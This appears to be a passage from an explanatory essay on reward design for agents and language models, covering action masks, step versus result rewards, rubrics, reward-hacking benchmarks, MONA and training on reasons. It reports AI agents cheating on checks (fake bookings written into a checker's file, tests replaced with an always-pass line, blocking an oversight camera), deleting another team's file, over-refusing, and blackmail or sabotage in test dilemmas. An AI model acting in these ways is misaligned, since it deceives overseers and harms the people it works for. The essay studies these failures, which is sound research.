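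*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) combines masks with rewards. A *behaviour tree* is a branching program that checks the subtasks in order at every step. To open a door, for example, the agent may only turn or move forward until it is next to the door, and then may only turn or operate the door. If it drops a key it has already picked up, it loses reward, and the tree goes back to the earlier subtask and its mask.

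The language model ChatGPT-5 wrote the trees, and a logic solver checked them against a model of the environment. In one case, the language model's rule counted a door as open only while the door was visible. The solver found that this rule failed when the agent stood in the doorway, and the language model corrected it.

In the hardest task, the agent had to find a key in one of six rooms, unlock a door and reach a goal. Average success was at least 80% with masks and at most 70% without them. The researchers also transferred agents from a related task to a drone simulator. When these agents could drop keys at random, they succeeded in 94% of runs with masks and 45% without. Without random drops, the figures were 97% and 94%. In a task with a block and two possible targets, agents without masks sometimes did slightly better because the masks ruled out some good solutions, but the differences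 were within the variation between training runs.

### Rules combined with demonstrations

Demonstrations show only what an agent may do, so an algorithm that simplifies them too much can lose a prohibition that every demonstrator respected. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the algorithm explicit safety rules along with the demonstrations.

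In one example, a robot has to reach a charging station, but if it gets wet, it must first dry off on a carpet. From five demonstrations, the algorithm builds a tree of observed events and merges similar branches into a small finite-state machine. The machine included the drying step when merging was cautious, but more aggressive merging left only the requirement that the robot reach the charger.

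The researchers then wrote the safety rule in temporal logic and allowed two states to merge only if they were at the same stage of the rule. As long as the demonstrations obey the rule, the resulting machine can't accept a forbidden sequence, however aggressively states are merged. Removing violations after learning is also safe, but in this example it gave a larger machine and made the error in the learned preferences about 22 times as large.

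The rule doesn't correct for other coincidences in the data. In every demonstration that included the carpet, the robot went straight from there to the charger, so with cautious merging, the algorithm inferred that the robot always had to do so.

The method treats the surroundings as an opponent and looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever the opponent does, which gives a guarantee for every run instead of an average. In a cocktail-making test, a robot had to pour two liquors in either order and then a third, while a person could borrow the bottles. Three demonstrations and one rule were enough to learn a machine with five states. The rule was that the third liquor must never come before the other two, but the formula in the paper only forbids pouring either of them immediately after it. Computing the strategies took almost ten minutes. The guarantee depends on the model of the person,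 who could borrow each bottle only once and had to return it within two robot actions.

The machine describes events instead of movements, so it can still apply when the surroundings change. In another test, an underwater robot learned to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path, it visited the fish first and still completed the task.

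### When rules become as long as the sequence

Rules are short when many sequences are acceptable and the forbidden ones have something in common. The table shows how many of the 1,024 ten-press sequences some simple rules leave:

| Rule | Sequences left |
|---|---|
| No rule | 1,024 |
| Never press B twice in a row | 144 |
| Press B exactly once | 10 |
| Never press the same button twice in a row | 2 |
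| Never press the same button twice in a row, and start with A | 1 |

The last row leaves only ABABABABAB. Two short rules are enough because the sequence has a simple pattern, and the same rules would work for a thousand presses.

AABABBBABA has no such obvious pattern. The designer can require A at the first press, A at the second, B at the third and so on, and each requirement halves the number of sequences left. After ten requirements only one sequence remains, but the designer has written out the whole sequence. Listing the forbidden sequences one by one would take 1,023 entries. Most long sequences have no short description in any notation, so even a cleverer set of rules can't specify them much more briefly than writing them out.

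## Rewarding results and rewarding steps in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, and the run ends when the model produces an end marker. This process has the same structure as the button panel that records every press, but with tens of thousands of buttons instead of two.

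Since the state holds the full history, any score $f$ for a finished text becomes a Markov reward if the designer gives it at the end marker, as with the one-line reward for ABABABABAB. A Markov reward can therefore express "AB or BA" and "press B exactly once" here, which it can't do on a panel that only counts presses. But the score can only use what is in the text. An agent may delete a file without leaving any trace there, and software that shortens old text to save memory removes part of the history. A goal for many texts together, such as "half of the stories should end happily", isn't a score for a single text.

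The designer still has to write $f$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits, so nobody can list a score for each one. In practice, $f$ is a program, a network trained on people's preferences, or a set of grading instructions for another model.

The model also has to learn from $f$. A pass-or-fail score is as sparse here as on the button panel, but the model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it doesn't start by typing at random.

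Developers usually want to keep some of what it learned, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Zhou and colleagues do. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing text $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy writes $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{f(y)/\beta}$$

The size of the reward matters here, although doubling every reward changed nothing on the button panel. Suppose the designer wants one exact text of 20 tokens, and the starting model has a 50% chance of getting each token right. With a reward of 1 for that text, 0 for all others and $\beta = 0.1$, even the best policy writes it only 2% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 99.8%.

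### Checking the result

The simplest design scores only the final result. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero this way, with an added reward for using the right format. According to its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), the model's score on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

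Suppose three pens cost €2 and the question is what 12 pens cost. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model that writes "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8" gets full reward. So does one that writes "12 − 4 = 8", a meaningless calculation that happens to give the right number. A model that sets up the problem correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong receives nothing.

### Scoring each step

The designer can instead score each step of the reasoning. In "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 9", the first step scores 1 and the second scores 0, which shows where the error is. But giving a point for every correct step also rewards the model for adding steps. Splitting the division into five trivial steps would get five points. One remedy is to reward the change each step makes in the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. These changes add up to the same total however many steps there are, as shaping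 bonuses do.

Scoring steps also requires deciding what counts as a step and whether each one is right. DeepSeek listed this method among its unsuccessful attempts because both decisions were difficult and models learn to exploit the network that does the scoring.

Zhou and colleagues had more success rewarding single tokens, the smallest possible steps. Their reward model reads an answer and generates a preferred answer rather than a number. Each token in the original answer gets a reward of 1 until the two answers first differ. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have continued the text differently, and 0 otherwise.

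They compared three ways of training on the same preference data. The table shows how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's, with 50% meaning no improvement:

| Task and model size | Ordinary reward model, one score at the end | Token scores added up and paid at the end | Token scores paid at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, 2 billion parameters | 61% | 80% | 83% |
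| Dialogue summaries, 7 billion | 54% | 78% | 81% |
| Safe answers, 2 billion | 59% | 71% | 88% |
| Safe answers, 7 billion | 60% | 64% | 81% |

For summaries, nearly all the gain came from computing the score differently, and giving it token by token added little. Token-by-token rewards mattered more for safe answers. Models trained with the ordinary reward learned to refuse almost everything. In the larger model, a separate helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23 with the ordinary reward, but only to −4.03 with token-by-token rewards. The error margins are wide. GPT-4 also supplied the original preferences for the summaries, so those win rates partly measure how well the models learned GPT-4's preferences.

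Judging steps gets harder as runs get longer. HackBench, a test from Meta, asks language models to find the commands that an AI research agent used to cheat. Its 169 runs contain an average of 264 commands each, and typically just one is a cheat. In most runs, the researchers inserted the cheat themselves. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cheats and false alarms, and all but two models scored below 53 (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*).

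A model also has to write out a step before anyone can score it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Matching a reference and ticking off a checklist

When a language model works as an agent, many of its steps are *tool calls*, which are requests for another program to do something, such as search a calendar. A designer can record a good sequence of calls and reward the agent for matching it. Of the rewards used for language models, this is the most similar to a reward for ABABABABAB.

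A *rubric* is a checklist that a person or another model applies to the finished run. For booking a meeting room, it might give one point for a real booking at a free time, one for checking that the time was free before booking, and one for leaving other records alone. Suppose the reference sequence is to read the calendar, look up rooms and book. Five runs would then score as follows:

| What the agent does | Result check | Exact match | Same calls in any order | Rubric |
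|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar, looks up rooms, books | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Looks up rooms, reads the calendar, books | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Checks a shared timetable instead, looks up rooms, books | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Books first, then reads the calendar and looks up rooms; the time happens to be free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reads the calendar, looks up rooms, writes a fake booking into the file that the checker reads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

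Exact matching rejects the second and third runs, although both are valid. Ignoring the order means the second run is accepted, but it also gives full marks to the fourth, which succeeded by luck. Exact matching rejects more good sequences as the number of independent calls grows. If an agent can make four enquiries in any order before booking, there are 24 good sequences, and the reference is only one of them. A partial-order plan, like those behind the permissive reward machines, would accept all 24 but still reject the shared timetable.

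Partial credit makes matching easier to learn from. *ToolRL* (2025) gave separate credit for the right tool, the right argument names and the right values, and found that this worked better than coarser matching. Zhou and colleagues' token scores are also a form of matching, but their reference adapts. After the first difference, the reward model continues from what the model wrote, so a different opening doesn't make everything after it wrong.

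Rubrics allow for different routes because they describe what good runs have in common. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained a model with checklists written for each question, and reported a gain of up to about 30% on a medical benchmark compared with training on a judge's single overall rating. The weights need to be chosen carefully, because if five items count equally, a summary that invents a fact but meets the other four requirements scores 4, while an accurate one that misses two formatting requirements scores 3. The designer can avoid this by making accuracy a constraint, so that an inaccurate summary gets no points.

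A rubric is also only as reliable as its judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy ways to cheat, such as editing the test files, and compared methods of catching them. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Extra tests hidden from the agents added very little.

### Cheating on a result check

All five booking runs pass the result check, including the fake one. Real checks have similar gaps. One widely used coding benchmark asks agents to fix old bugs in public software, and NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent can look up the later version where the bug is already fixed.

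Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models and audited every run. On average, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning of automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

Closing loopholes can work better than forbidding models to use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment removed 87.7% of the cheating without lowering success. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was difficult to find.

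Sometimes the instruction is underspecified. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked an OpenAI model to show its ability at chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 runs. When a note defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model didn't use the program in any of five runs, and it lost.

An agent's beliefs about what the checker will accept also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. These experiments varied what the agents read without changing their training.

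The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

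OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures for individual models are uncertain; for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker's results don't show how much of the spread comes from reward design, because the finished models it compares also differ in size, data and safety training.

### Approving steps in place of results

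A result reward also shapes the steps that lead up to the result, which is how an agent learns to prepare a cheat several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this. Ordinary training credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its own immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

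$$\max_{a_t}\; r(s_t,a_t) + A(s_t,a_t)$$

The overseer sets the approval $A$ by judging how useful the step looks for the future, without waiting for its results. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to plan beyond what the overseer can foresee.

In the MONA paper's coding test, a model first writes tests and then a program that must pass them. Suppose its programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones always. Ordinary training favours trivial tests, which have an average return of 1 compared with 0.6 for thorough ones. Adding an overseer's approval to that return may not be enough. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 and trivial ones 0.3, the totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so trivial tests still earn more. Under MONA, only the approval scores count when the model writes the tests, so it writes thorough ones.

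The trained models behaved much like this. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to write easy tests, which its programs passed without becoming correct. In a second experiment, a model handling loan applications was supposed to leave out a sensitive detail about the applicant at one step, but could pass it in disguised form to the step that made the decision. In a third, an agent on a grid earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and could block the camera that was meant to stop it after the first box. MONA prevented both tricks.

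An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. A mediocre chess player wouldn't approve of a brilliant sacrifice, however often it won. MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into one step. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* mentions an example from the MONA work, in which a program gets a high score by replacing its tests with a line that always reports success. If the overseer misses that, the agent will learn it. So the method suits tasks where a person can tell a sensible step from a bad one but can't check all the consequences.

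### Caring about outcomes and caring about how they come about

Rewarding steps is not the same as producing an agent that cares about steps. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is concerned with the second. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes desires about the state of the world after a plan is finished, or long after, from desires that can also depend on what happens along the way. (This is narrower than Marklund and colleagues' use of "consequentialist", which allows an outcome to be a whole history of observations.)

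Whether behaviour looks rational can depend on whether results or steps are rewarded. For example, a restaurant customer might keep paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This wastes money if the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, but it makes sense if they enjoy making the waiter run. Preferences over whole histories can justify any behaviour, as in Shah's construction.

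Byrnes describes a hypothetical AI that scores each plan by whether there will be many paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control. The second criterion can't be reduced to a ranking of final states, because an AI that only considered whether humans were in control at the end could take control away and hand it back later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on coherent preferences Byrnes discusses, made what amounts to a reply in a 2021 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo, arguing that the danger lies largely in the plans themselves. Plans that achieve something very difficult tend to involve gaining resources and removing obstacles, whatever the planner wants. Byrnes accepts much of this, and criticizes people who think a powerful AI could do without preferences about the distant future. It is still disputed whether a second desire can hold the first in check. That depends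 on how well the AI's concept of "humans remain in control" holds up when the AI searches for plans that score well on both desires, since the search will also find plans that technically fit the concept without keeping humans in control.

Such a desire is also hard to train because, as Byrnes points out, a penalty for lying looks the same from the outside as a penalty for getting caught lying. The four designs above and MONA all score visible behaviour or its results, so an agent could respond to any of them by learning to look good to the scorer. Byrnes expects this to lead future agents to scheme, and proposes rewards that also draw on what happens inside the agent, but has no finished design.

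### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic has tested how far training carries over to situations it didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on examples of an AI resolving such dilemmas, or on other material:

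| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training showed the right action every time but changed little. Adding reasons helped a lot. The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though the AI in it only gives advice and never faces a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour.

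The quality of the reasons in the advice data seems to have mattered more than how far its setting was from the test. A model had rewritten each answer in the data to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

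Most of these experiments trained models on written examples, so they don't directly compare reward functions. However, Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts with rewards. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and they say developers still need rewards consistent with the constitution.

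Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, cautioned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since a model can pass the tests a team thought to run and still fail in situations nobody thought of. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.
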